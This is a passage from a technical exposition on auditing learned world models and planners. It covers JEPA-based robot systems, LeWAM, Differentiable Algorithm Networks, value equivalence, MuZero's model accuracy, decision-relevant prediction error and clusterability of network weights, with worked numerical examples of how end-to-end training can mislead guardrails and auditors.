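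The table marks which losses reach each module, but not how much each loss matters. On DROID, the inverse-dynamics loss has a weight of 100 at level 1, compared with 1 for the prediction loss, and makes up almost all of the total loss. An auditor who knew only that the prediction loss reaches the encoder would misjudge what mainly trains it.

In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), the encoder does learn from something like a cost. The paper trains the encoder to make the distance between two latent states reflect the number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other, so that the planner's cost falls steadily on the way to the goal. If the next state is at distance 4 from the goal, the present state should be at about 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96, where 0.99 is a discount factor that makes distant steps count slightly less. The value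 loss penalises the difference between the present state's distance and this target, with more weight on errors where the data show a shorter route than the encoder's distance implies. A stop-gradient holds the next state's distance fixed, so this comparison adjusts only the present state's distance.

Despite the resemblance, this loss fits the cost to its targets rather than minimising it. If the encoder gave all states the same vector, every distance would be 0, while the target for any state other than the goal would be 1. The encoder therefore can't bring the loss to zero by representing every state as the goal.

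Destrade and colleagues also compared two training schedules. Joint training uses the value and prediction losses to train everything together. Separate training uses the value loss to train the encoder alone, then the prediction loss to train the world model on top of it. Across three variants of the method and three sets of navigation tasks, separate training had the higher success rate in seven of the nine cases and tied in the other two. With the basic method and larger steps, it succeeded in 94 per cent of trials, against 75 per cent for joint training. These are small simulated tasks with 80 to 200 trials per result, so the smaller differences mean little. But joint training showed no advantage on these tasks that would make up for being harder to audit.

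Some older systems include rewards in their losses. According to Fu and colleagues, Dreamer learns its latent dynamics by reconstructing pixels, while TD-MPC2 grounds them in predictions of reward and value. MuZero, a game-playing system, learns a model that predicts rewards, values and good moves without reconstructing the board or screen. A recorded reward is a fixed target, so an encoder can't lower a reward-prediction loss by representing a bad state as a good one. Maes and colleagues point out that systems such as DreamerV4 train a policy largely on trajectories generated by the world model, and that the finished policy can then act without the world model. This makes the policy a bypass like LeCun's Mode-1.

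The table below collects these cases, roughly in order of increasing coupling. It omits the small networks that encode actions, and for the last three systems it lists only losses that shape the world model.

| System | Loss | Encoder | World model | Other trained modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC | Prediction | frozen | ✓ | – |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | Prediction | frozen | ✓ | projector |
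| | SIGReg | frozen | – | projector |
| LeWorldModel | Prediction | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| | SIGReg | ✓ | – | – |
| H-JEPA with two levels | Level-1 prediction | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| | Level-2 prediction | ✓ | – | level-2 encoder and predictor |
| | SIGReg, both levels | ✓ | – | level-2 encoder |
| | Inverse dynamics, both levels (DROID only) | ✓ | – | level-2 encoder, inverse-dynamics networks |
| Value-guided JEPA, separate | Value | ✓ | – | – |
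| | Prediction | – | ✓ | – |
| Value-guided JEPA, joint | Value | ✓ | – | – |
| | Prediction | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Dreamer | Image reconstruction | ✓ | ✓ | image decoder |
| TD-MPC2 | Reward and value prediction | ✓ | ✓ | reward and value predictors |
| MuZero | Reward, value and move prediction | ✓ | ✓ | predictors of each |

Among the systems here with a trainable encoder, only the separate version of value-guided JEPA has one mark per column. Even so, its world model learned to work with one particular encoder, and there is no reason to expect it to work with another.

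### LeWAM

LeWAM, which Fu and colleagues released in October 2026, adds a policy to this kind of world model and trains everything at once. It has about 17 million weights. An encoder turns each camera image into a latent state of 192 numbers. A predictor with two branches then uses the latent states of two recent images: the state branch predicts the latent state five steps ahead, and the action branch proposes the next ten actions. The total loss is a sum:

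L = L_dyn + L_act + 0.04 · L_sig

L_dyn is the squared error of the predicted latent state, and L_sig is SIGReg. L_act trains the action branch with flow matching. Training mixes a recorded action with random noise, and the branch learns to predict the action minus the noise. If the recorded action is 5, the noise is 1 and the mixture is a quarter action, the branch receives 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2, and the correct prediction is 5 − 1 = 4. After training, the branch starts from pure noise and reaches an action in eight small steps, each based on its prediction at that point. Different noise can lead to different actions, so the branch can propose several plans for the same situation.

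The branches exchange information through attention, which lets one part of a network use values computed in another, and a mask limits which values each part can use. The state branch predicts from the past latent states and the recorded actions. The noisy actions use the past latent states, the noisy actions before them and the goal, but never the clean recorded actions, which would reveal the correct output. Only the noisy actions have access to the goal, so the state branch cannot use it to make its prediction.

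For an auditor that is a real point in LeWAM's favour. But the mask restricts information within a single calculation and doesn't keep the losses apart. The action branch's weights process the recorded actions that the state branch draws on, so L_dyn changes some of the action branch's weights. The state branch's weights process the past latent states that the noisy actions draw on, so L_act changes some of the state branch's weights. The resulting table is nearly full:

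| Loss | Encoder | State branch | Action branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, L_dyn | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Action, L_act | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| SIGReg, L_sig | ✓ | – | – |

Only a few components, such as the final layer of each branch, learn from one branch's loss alone. Fu and colleagues compute the target of L_dyn with the encoder they are training, and they don't say whether they apply a stop-gradient to that target. The marks would be the same either way, because the encoder also produces the input, and gradients from L_dyn reach it through that path.

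To plan, LeWAM samples action sequences from its policy and uses the state branch to predict where each one leads. It then refines the sequences with a few gradient steps while keeping all weights fixed. The planning objective is again the distance between the predicted and goal latent states. Because L_act helps train the encoder, learning to imitate recorded actions also changes the distance used to evaluate plans.

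Fu and colleagues tested LeWAM on ten simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. LeWAM reached the goal in 93.5 per cent of trials on average, against 50.9 per cent for LeWorldModel. The gap was largest on tasks with a lot of physical contact. On a task where two robot arms pass an object between them, LeWAM scored 83.3 per cent and LeWorldModel scored 2.8 per cent.

They also used linear probes to see how the latent state had changed. A linear probe is a simple weighted sum fitted to recover a known quantity from the latent state. Its R² is 1 if it recovers the quantity perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average. These are the scores for LeWorldModel followed by LeWAM:

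| Task | Objects | Robot's own body | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (pushing a block) | 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.80 → 0.86 | 0.29 → 0.40 |
| Cube (moving a cube) | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.58 → 0.67 | 0.17 → 0.37 |
| Scene (cube, drawer, window, buttons) | 0.40 → 0.48 | 0.37 → 0.78 | 0.07 → 0.39 |
| Puzzle (pressing buttons) | 0.60 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.70 | 0.16 → 0.33 |

LeWAM's latent state contains more linearly readable information about the robot's body and what the demonstrator did next. Information about objects decreases on two tasks, sharply on Puzzle, where the task centers on the objects. One would expect this from an encoder that also has to support a policy, though a probe can't show which information the rest of the system uses.

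Joint training is only one of several differences between LeWorldModel and LeWAM, so the whole rise from 50.9 to 93.5 per cent should not be attributed to it. LeWAM has a policy, which LeWorldModel lacks, and refines the policy's proposals with gradients, whereas LeWorldModel searches with the cross-entropy method. Their encoders and training schedules also differ.

Fu and colleagues removed one difference between the systems by taking away LeWAM's policy and giving both the cross-entropy planner. LeWAM then did worse on Push-T (84.0 per cent against 92.4) and better on Cube (86.0 against 63.8). This doesn't settle whether joint training improves the world model, because the two results conflict and the systems' encoders and schedules still differ.

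Another experiment keeps the policy and the planner but replaces the encoder with a frozen one from earlier training. Over four simulated tasks, planning succeeded in 91.5 per cent of trials with the jointly trained encoder and 82.7 per cent with the better of two frozen versions. On physical robots, where the policy acts without planning, the frozen encoder did about as well, with 32 successes in 90 trials against 30 for the jointly trained one. Freezing stops both losses from training the encoder, and the frozen encoder was also trained differently beforehand, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the action loss either. A better test, which Fu and colleagues don't report, would add a stop-gradient between the action loss and the encoder and leave the rest of LeWAM unchanged.

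Their results do show how much LeWAM depends on its policy. On those four tasks, the policy with the jointly trained encoder succeeded in 86.7 per cent of trials without planning, and planning added about 5 percentage points. An auditor who examined only the world model and the cost would have missed the module that succeeds in most trials on its own.

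## What end-to-end training does to a world model

A world model trained with a loss on behaviour can become more useful to its planner by predicting the world less accurately. *Differentiable Algorithm Networks for Composable Robot Learning* (Karkus, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

A Differentiable Algorithm Network (DAN) is a robot controller made of modules for jobs such as vision, localisation and planning. The planning module runs an ordinary planning algorithm, written so that gradients can pass through every step. A loss on the robot's final choice of action can therefore train the world model and the rewards that the planner uses. Karkus and colleagues intended the modules to co-adapt during this training and "compensate for each others' imperfections".

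### A false model that gives the right route

In their example, a robot starts in cell A and has to reach an apple in cell G without stepping in the puddles in D and E. It can move right, left, up or down. The route they give implies this layout:

| A (start) | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D (puddle) | E (puddle) | F |
| G (apple) | H | I |

The safe route is A, B, C, F, I, H, G, which takes six moves.

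The planner uses value iteration, which works out in rounds how good each cell is. It counts rewards instead of costs, so higher is better, and all values start at zero. In each round, for every move from a cell, the planner adds the move's reward to the previous value of the cell where the world model predicts the move will end. The highest total becomes the starting cell's new value. The apple's reward therefore spreads backwards by one predicted move per round.

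With an accurate world model, it spreads along the safe route like this:

1. H gets a positive value, because moving left from H reaches the apple.
2. I gets one, because moving left from I reaches H.
3. F gets one, because moving down from F reaches I.
4. C gets one, because moving down from C reaches F.

The planner would reach B in round 5 and A in round 6, but Karkus and colleagues gave it a horizon of four rounds, so it stops at C. Every route from A to the apple that takes four moves or fewer crosses a puddle in D or E. The planner can't find the way around the puddles, even though its world model and rewards are perfectly accurate.

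After end-to-end training with the same four-step planner, the world model had learned to predict that moving right from A ends in C, two cells away, and had learned similar jumps elsewhere. The jump from A shortens the route only to five moves, so the four-step planner needs at least one more jump. Suppose the model also predicts that moving down from C ends in I and that moving left from I ends in G. The reward then reaches I in round 1, C in round 2 and A in round 3, and the planner correctly chooses to move right from A.

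The real robot gets only as far as B. There the planner runs again and chooses to move right, because C has a high value. It then chooses down at C and F, and left at I and H. The robot follows the six-move route without a mistake, although several of the predictions used to plan it were false.

This world model's predictions would fail a test of accuracy, but replacing only the world model with an accurate one would make the robot perform badly, just as correcting only the converter made the ribbon shop's prices wrong.

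The jumps would also defeat a guardrail. Suppose a worker is standing in B and a guardrail cost penalises that cell. The predicted route goes directly from A to C, so it incurs no penalty, and the robot drives through B. This could happen even if the designers had written the guardrail perfectly and tested it on thousands of real states.

In a second example, training distorts a probability. The robot should move right from A to B and then down, but it can't observe its position, and each move has a 40 per cent chance of leaving it where it was. Moving down from A leads into a puddle, so the best policy is to move right several times before going down. A planner that uses less computation acts as if the robot were certainly in its most likely position. After one attempt to move right, that position is B, so the planner goes down despite the 40 per cent chance that the robot is still in A.

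After end-to-end training, the model's failure probability was above 0.5. If it is 0.55, the most likely position after one move is still A, so the planner moves the robot right again. After the second move, the model's probability that the robot is still at A is 0.55², or about 0.30, and the planner moves it down. The true failure probability is 0.4, so the true probability that the robot is still at A is 0.4² = 0.16. The false failure rate makes the robot more cautious than its planner would otherwise make it.

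### The same effect in larger mazes

Karkus and colleagues also trained robots in random mazes of 19 by 19 cells and tested them in 500 new ones. In the simplest version, the robot knows where it is and has a complete map. They handicapped it in two ways. One was to let the planner look only 25 steps ahead, when most mazes needed more. The other was to use a movement model that makes the same prediction in every cell and so cannot represent walls. These are the percentages of trials in which the robot reached its goal:

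| Handicap | Models trained separately for accuracy | Models trained end to end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Short planner | 59.0 | 97.8 |
| Movement model without walls | 34.2 | 100 |
| Both | 33.2 | 95.0 |

With the short planner, the trained model again predicted that moves go farther than they do. With both handicaps, it merged a turn and the following step into one predicted move. When the movement model had no walls, training instead raised the penalty for collisions, which kept the robot away from obstacles. The higher penalty made up for a defect in another module, but an auditor who read only the rewards might mistake it for extra caution.

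The first row of the table suggests that end-to-end training helps mainly when there is a fault to compensate for. It doesn't show that the jointly trained model stayed accurate without a fault, because success rates measure routes rather than the model's predictions.

Results were more encouraging in another version of the task, where the robot has to work out its position from camera images. A separately trained vision module passes on three values showing whether each of the three cells ahead is blocked. With that module fixed and the rest trained jointly, the robot succeeded in 97.4 per cent of trials. With everything trained jointly and the three values replaced by 16 numbers with no set meaning, it succeeded in 99.0 per cent. The readable interface therefore lowered the success rate by at most 1.6 percentage points, little more than chance could produce in 500 trials.

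Dividing the system into modules also helped training, even though training changed what the modules did. On the hardest version, where the map leaves out the furniture, the fully joint DAN succeeded in 99.8 per cent of trials and an ordinary network trained on the same data succeeded in 38.4 per cent, though Karkus and colleagues searched only briefly for good settings for the ordinary network. They also acknowledge that the DAN's gains come "at the cost of reduced model reusability". This is a disadvantage for auditors as well as engineers, because a test of a world model supports conclusions about another system only if the model still works in that system.

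### Rewards that make up for a weak planner

The raised collision penalty had a precedent in *QMDP-Net* (Karkus, Hsu and Lee, 2017), which studied a robot that has a map of a maze but doesn't know its own position. Its planning algorithm, QMDP, scores each action at every possible position, then averages the scores, weighted by how likely each position is. QMDP calculates the scores as if the robot will know its position after the next move, so an action gets no credit for helping the robot locate itself.

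Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in two places. Turning left is worth 10 in the first and 7 in the second, turning right is worth 7 in the first and 10 in the second, and staying is worth 9 in both. Either turn is worth 8.5 on average and staying is worth 9, so the robot stays, learns nothing about its position and faces the same choice at the next step. If staying were worth 1.5 less in both places, its average would fall to 7.5 and the robot would turn.

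Karkus and colleagues tested this idea in a maze of 29 by 29 cells. With the correct rewards, QMDP reached the goal in 63.2 per cent of trials. Multiplying the penalty for staying put by 20 raised the success rate only to 65.0 per cent. Multiplying that penalty by 50 and the penalty for right turns by 10 raised the rate to 93.0 per cent. They changed these rewards by hand, without training, so the experiment shows that incorrect rewards can improve a planner's behaviour, but not that training will find such rewards.

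The later DAN experiments provide evidence that training does find them. In a smaller maze with the same kind of uncertainty, end-to-end training penalised staying put heavily and changed the world model in ways that broke the symmetry between moves. The success rate rose from 63.8 to 99.6 per cent. QMDP-net, a network that runs the QMDP algorithm with a trained model, also did well in the 29 by 29 maze, with a success rate of 98.0 per cent. However, part of its advantage came from its training examples. Karkus and colleagues trained it only on QMDP's successful runs, and when they included failed runs, it did no better than QMDP.

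QMDP-net uses a model of the robot's movement in two places, to estimate the robot's position and to plan its route. Both versions describe the same robot in the same maze, but they differ after training, and forcing them to be identical sometimes produced worse policies. In the planner's version, the predicted effects of an action didn't match those of the real action with the same number. An auditor who tested the position estimator's version would learn little about the one used to choose the route.

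More planning can also make such a system worse. Karkus and colleagues trained a network with 90 rounds of value iteration and tested it on the floor plan of a building at MIT. Its success rate rose from 86.2 to 96.0 per cent with 180 rounds, but fell to 91.4 per cent with 450. With an accurate model, extra rounds should improve the values. A learned model can instead become fitted to the number of rounds used in training, so the model needs to be tested again after the planner is upgraded.

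### Value equivalence

These models raise the question of which false models are good enough to plan with. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, give a precise answer. Their starting point is the Bellman operator, which performs the kind of update that value iteration repeats, but for a fixed policy π. For any function v that gives each state a number,

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ · v(S′) ]

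Here A is the action taken in state s under π, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state, γ is a discount factor below 1, and E is the average over the possible actions and next states. Applying the operator repeatedly to any v gives the policy's true value, which is the expected total discounted reward from each state.

A world model has its own version of the operator, T̃_π, which uses the model's predicted rewards and next states. The model is value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

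T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

The condition requires only that the two averages agree for the chosen policies and functions, not that the predicted states be correct. Larger sets allow fewer models, and if Π contains every policy and V every function, only a perfect model qualifies. *Proper* value equivalence is weaker and requires only that the model give the correct long-run value of each policy in Π.

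Grimm and colleagues proved that this weaker condition is enough for planning. If a model gives the correct value for every deterministic policy, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. The model can treat irrelevant features, such as the background of an image, in any way, which helps because its capacity is limited. But the guarantee covers only the reward that defines the values, and a guardrail may measure something else.

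### A guardrail on an averaged state

Suppose the warehouse robot is about to enter an aisle. There is an even chance that the aisle is blocked, which leads to a state worth 2, or that it is clear but a worker is standing close to the robot's path, which leads to a state worth 4. The world model always predicts a single state worth 3, with a half-blocked aisle and nobody in it. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.9, the Bellman operator gives

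environment: 0.9 × (½ × 2 + ½ × 4) = 2.7

model: 0.9 × 3 = 2.7

The model is value equivalent for this step, and a planner that cares only about the task loses nothing by using it. Now add a guardrail cost of 10 for coming close to a worker:

| State | Probability | Task value | Guardrail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked aisle | ½ | 2 | 0 |
| Clear aisle, worker nearby | ½ | 4 | 10 |
| The model's prediction | – | 3 | 0 |

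The true expected guardrail cost is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, but the model gives 0. The guardrail's formula is correct and the model is exactly right about the task, so an auditor who checked them separately could pass both and still approve a robot that ignores a 50% chance of a near miss.

The definition suggests adding the guardrail cost to V. The model would then have to predict a state with a cost of 5 as well as a value of 3. That would be enough if the planner adds up costs, but not if a hard rule rejects any state with a cost of 10, because a predicted cost of 5 would pass. For a hard rule, V has to include the rule's pass-or-fail output, so that the model predicts the probability of a violation. In general, a model is safe to use with a guardrail only if training or testing has covered the exact function that the guardrail computes.

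Models that predict a single averaged state are common. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that a deterministic model, which always predicts one outcome, can be enough for correct one-step values even when the environment is random. They present this as support for the usual practice of training deterministic models.

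They also found that some losses favour the averaged state over the truth. A typical loss for this purpose samples a predicted state and a real next state, then squares the difference between their values. In the aisle example, the correct model predicts each outcome half the time. Its prediction matches the real outcome in half of the samples and misses by 2 in the other half, for a squared error of 4, so its average loss is 2. A model that always predicts 3 always misses by 1, so its average loss is 1. Gradient descent would therefore move away from the correct model.

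The extra loss comes from the spread of the model's own predictions. Voelcker and colleagues correct for it by drawing several predictions and subtracting their variance. Both models then have a loss of 1. This removes the bias against the correct model, but training would favor that model only if the loss depended on the worker.

### MuZero on unfamiliar policies

The best-known case is MuZero, a game-playing system whose parts are all trained together by losses on rewards, values and moves. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, reducing this loss also reduces an upper bound on the model's error in proper value equivalence. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how close trained agents come to proper value equivalence.

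They used three deterministic tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout, and saved each agent at several points in training. To measure a model's error, they took a real state and a sequence of actions, and compared the total discounted reward the model predicted with the total the real environment gave.

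The models were most accurate on the policy that had collected their training data. Their error on that policy was close to zero over short sequences, but it grew steadily as the sequences approached the maximum training length, which was ten steps in the first two tasks and five in Breakout. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for that policy.

The model's predictions were worse for other policies. He and colleagues took every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task, and of four actions in the other two, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely the sequence, the larger the model's error. This pattern held in all three tasks and became clearer with more training, perhaps because the agents' choices became more predictable.

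No sensible agent would choose most of those sequences, so they also tested each saved model on the same agent's policy from other points in training. Every model was most accurate on the policy from the same point in training as the model. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, early models made large errors on the better policies the agent learned later. A planner that relies on such a model may fail to recognise a better policy when its search reaches one.

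MuZero's behaviour largely hides this weakness, because the search doesn't treat all actions equally. The agent has a policy network that gives each action a prior probability P(a). At each step of the search, MuZero tries the action with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the action's estimated value, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries and c is about 1.25. Suppose two actions have equal estimated values but priors of 0.95 and 0.05. After 16 tries of the first action and none of the second, the formula's second term is 0.28 for the first action and 0.25 for the second, so the search tries the first again. With equal priors, it would have tried the second action on its second try.

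The policy network learns to imitate the agent's past choices, so it directs the search towards actions that the training data cover well. He et al. tested this in the pole task and found smaller value errors in trajectories that the search simulated with the policy prior than in those it simulated with equal priors.

They then gave all actions equal priors during planning and replaced the value network with random simulated play, so that any benefit from planning had to come from the model. In the pole task, planning with the learned model worked to some extent but did far worse than planning with the true rules of the environment. In the spacecraft task and Breakout, it failed completely. With the policy prior restored, planning improved slightly on the policy network's own choices in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout.

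These tasks are small, and He and colleagues warn that their conclusions don't automatically extend to other methods. They also didn't run the same tests on a model trained only to predict observations. Such a model could be just as inaccurate about actions missing from its data, so joint training may not be the whole cause. Auditors can learn little about the model's accuracy elsewhere from a good record in normal use, and that matters more to them than the cause.

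A hard guardrail could push the robot into those unfamiliar situations. If the guardrail rejects the route that the policy network favours, the planner has to choose among routes with low priors, where the model is least accurate. Even if the rejection is correct, the auditor would also need to test the model on the routes that remain.

### When a model trained only to predict fails

A world model trained only on prediction has a clearer job than one trained end to end, and an auditor can check its predictions against what happens, but its training doesn't reflect what the planner needs. Researchers call this problem objective mismatch. The training loss measures how well the model predicts, while its users care how well the agent acts, and the two often have little to do with each other. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*,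 argue that recent work on world models has run into this old problem again by judging models on the quality of their generated video.

Yu and colleagues grant that a model accurate everywhere would be enough for planning, but point out that a model of limited size can't be accurate everywhere. The puddle grid shows that even a perfect model isn't enough if the planner is too weak.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) give a clear case of the mismatch in *Not All Errors Matter*. An agent on an 8 by 8 grid has to pick up a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal on the other side. They trained a small network to predict the next state from 12,000 random moves. Random moves rarely pick up the key, so the network never properly learned the effect of picking it up. When the agent picks up the key, the number for "carrying the key" should become 1, but the network predicted 0.19. The door opens only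 if that number is above 0.5.

The model therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent wandered on the near side of the wall, succeeding in 0 per cent of trials. The model's total prediction error was about the same as that of other models with which the agent succeeded 97 per cent of the time. This model was trained without any loss on behaviour, so co-adaptation can't explain the failure. Training a world model without the planner's losses protects its meaning, but doesn't ensure that it is accurate where planning depends on it.

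### Which errors an auditor should measure

Wang and colleagues designed their grid to separate the size of a model's error from where in the state it occurs. Each state is described by twelve numbers, six of which matter to the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as a colour and some randomly moving objects. Wang and colleagues started from a perfect model and added noise to its predictions.

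Two world models had almost identical total errors, 0.151 and 0.152, but the agent succeeded in 97 per cent of trials with the first and 37 per cent with the second. The first model had noise only on the distractions, while the second had less noise there but some on the numbers that matter. The agent also succeeded in 97 per cent of trials with a perfect model, so the first model's errors did not lower the agent's success rate.

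To capture the difference, they propose decision-relevant prediction error, or DRPE. It is the average, over the steps of a prediction, of

Σⱼ wⱼ · (predictedⱼ − trueⱼ)²

where the sum runs over the numbers in the state. The weight wⱼ is the average change in the best achievable value when number j changes and the others stay fixed, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The agent's horizontal position has a weight of 0.29, the state of the door 0.10 and every distraction 0. Giving all six relevant numbers equal weight worked just as well, which is convenient, because an auditor is more likely to know which quantities matter than by how much.

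How much each error in a world model matters depends on the task, and a new hazard can change it. Wang and colleagues added a second goal and made the colour determine which of the two was safe and which was a hazard that ended the trial. They compared two models, one with noise on the colour and the other with noise on a different distraction. Both gave 97 per cent success on the original task. On the new task, the model with colour noise dropped to 82 per cent while the other stayed at 97, even though the model with colour noise had slightly lower total error. Adding a guardrail to a finished robot can similarly make a detail important that nobody previously had a reason to check.

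An auditor of a guardrail should therefore weight each quantity by how much it changes the guardrail's output. In the aisle example, a worker's presence may not affect the task and so get a weight of 0 in the task's DRPE, but it would get most of the weight in the guardrail's version.

DRPE isn't a sufficient test, however. Across 55 models, 48 of which were perfect models with added noise, its correlation with success was −0.84, compared with −0.25 for total error. A correlation of −1 would mean that higher error always goes with lower success. Among the other seven models, which were trained networks, both measures had a correlation of +0.43, so higher errors tended to go with more success. The network with the lowest DRPE of the seven, 0.011, was trained to predict only the six relevant numbers. It succeeded in 4 per cent of trials because its predictions drifted into states unlike any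 in its training data.

Averages can also hide rare events, as with the key. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring errors separately on events that decide the outcome, and reporting the error for each quantity instead of a single total. They also recommend testing with the planner and search depth that the agent will use, since errors on relevant quantities did more harm the further ahead the planner looked. For a guardrail, the deciding events are near misses, which may be so rare in ordinary data that an auditor has to stage them.

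Measured error also depends on which actions are tested. Wang and colleagues measured DRPE on actions from a fixed policy, not on the ones their planner would choose. Yu and colleagues note that planners seek out states where a model's predictions are too optimistic, as the warehouse robot's planner did when it picked the one route whose prediction left out the worker. An auditor should therefore also measure the guardrail's errors on the routes the planner chooses, including those it chooses after the guardrail has rejected its first choice.

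This was easier on the grid than it would be on a real robot, because Wang and colleagues had built the environment and knew which numbers mattered. Their attempt to estimate the weights from data failed. A robot's latent state has no number labelled "worker nearby". The auditor can still compare the guardrail's output on predicted states with what happened, but the record of what happened must not come from the robot's own encoder. If the encoder leaves workers out, the predicted and encoded states will agree, and the guardrail will output 0 for both even when a worker is nearby.

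## Measuring separation in the weights

An auditor with a copy of a robot's network has all its weights, but an independent record of what the robot encountered can be hard to get. The auditor might therefore hope to tell from the weights alone whether the network has separate parts. Clusterability measures structural modularity by how well a network's weight graph divides into groups with little weight between them. Computing it requires no test data or knowledge of the task.

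### From a network to a score

Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020) represent a network as a graph in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*. Each unit is a node, and edges connect units in neighbouring layers. An edge's weight is the absolute value of the network weight between its two units.

Suppose the ribbon shop also sells string, in packs of 4 metres at 1 euro a metre, and takes 50 cents off the string for every metre of ribbon in the order. A network with six units can compute both prices:

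| Connection | Weight | Edge in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Ribbon packs → ribbon metres | 2 | 2 |
| Ribbon metres → ribbon price | 3 | 3 |
| String packs → string metres | 4 | 4 |
| String metres → string price | 1 | 1 |
| Ribbon metres → string price | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The obvious division puts the three ribbon units in one group and the three string units in the other. The normalised cut scores a division into groups X₁ to Xₖ:

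n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave the group. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), adds up the weights of the edges attached to each of its units, so an edge inside the group counts twice. Here the only edge between the two groups is the discount, with a weight of 0.5, and each group has a volume of 2 × 5 + 0.5 = 10.5. The normalised cut is 0.5/10.5 + 0.5/10.5, or about 0.095. A lower value means the groups are more separate. Dividing it by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's volume that crosses its boundary, which is about 5 per cent.

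Newman's Q, introduced earlier for unweighted connections, has a weighted version:

Q = Σᵢ [ inside(Xᵢ) / T − (vol(Xᵢ) / 2T)² ]

T is the total weight of all edges, 10.5 here, and inside(Xᵢ) is the weight of the edges within group Xᵢ. Q is therefore 10/10.5 − 2 × (10.5/21)², or about 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two equal groups. Searching for the highest Q also determines the number of groups, whereas the normalised cut requires choosing that number beforehand.

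Six units can form two groups in only 31 ways, but a network with a thousand units has far too many divisions to try. Spectral clustering avoids trying them all, but it is an approximation and can miss the best division. It gives every unit a number, chosen so that strongly connected units get similar numbers without all the numbers being equal. (The numbers form an eigenvector of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from the edge weights.) In the example, the ribbon units get 1.00, 0.93 and 1.00, while string packs, string metres and string price get −1.10, −1.03 and −0.40. Splitting the units at zero recovers the two products. The string price is nearest to zero because the discount links it to the ribbon. For k groups, the method computes k numbers for each unit and groups the units whose numbers are close.

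A low normalised cut may only reflect how many weights are near zero, because a network with few connections usually divides fairly well however those connections are arranged. Filan and colleagues therefore compare each network with copies in which they have randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps the values but destroys their arrangement. The six-unit network has 288 possible shuffles, counting missing connections as zeros. None has a lower normalised cut than the real network, but 16 of them, or one in 18, have the same one. A larger network can differ more clearly from its shuffles.

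### Small image networks

Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units to classify small grey images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and objects and animals (CIFAR-10). In a final phase of training, they pruned 90 per cent of the weights. For each row below, they trained ten networks, divided each into four groups and compared it with 320 shuffled versions of it. Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen units at each step.

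| Images | Dropout | Networks with a lower n-cut than every shuffle | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

The third column makes the networks look more modular than they are. It shows how reliably the trained networks differ from their shuffles, but the difference itself is small. An average of 2.00 over four groups means that half the weight attached to a typical group crosses its boundary. For the shuffled MNIST networks, the figure is 51 per cent. Even in the best row, Fashion-MNIST with dropout, it is 43 per cent. Untrained networks score between 2.3 and 2.45, or about 60 per cent, but much of the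 improvement over them comes from pruning, since the shuffled networks improve too. These figures support Filan and colleagues' description of their networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The results were worse on CIFAR-10, where five of the ten networks trained without dropout were less clusterable than all of their own shuffles. These networks classified only about 42 per cent of test images correctly, so they may not be typical of networks that learn the task well. The result also depends on the number of groups. With seven groups instead of four, all ten MNIST networks trained without dropout had lower normalised cuts than their shuffles.

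Filan and colleagues tested whether learning causes the effect by training networks on random noise with random labels. The networks learned nothing from 60,000 such images, and none of the 20 had a lower normalised cut than all its shuffles. With 3,000 images and longer training, the networks without dropout memorised the labels. All ten of these had a lower normalised cut than every one of their shuffles, with an average of 1.88, the same as for Fashion-MNIST.

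Clusterability therefore seems to come with learning, whether or not the task has meaningful parts. Recognising clothes might divide into recognising sleeves and recognising soles. Random labels on random noise have no such parts, yet the networks that memorised them were just as clusterable, so an auditor can't treat a cluster as evidence of a function that a person could name.

The work that replaced this paper in 2021 made similarly guarded claims, finding that trained networks are typically more clusterable than untrained ones and often more clusterable than random networks with the same weights. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, where they found that pre-trained models form "highly enmeshed clusters". They also trained networks to be more clusterable, but reported that this did not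 make the clusters specialise more in particular tasks.

### Same prices, different graph

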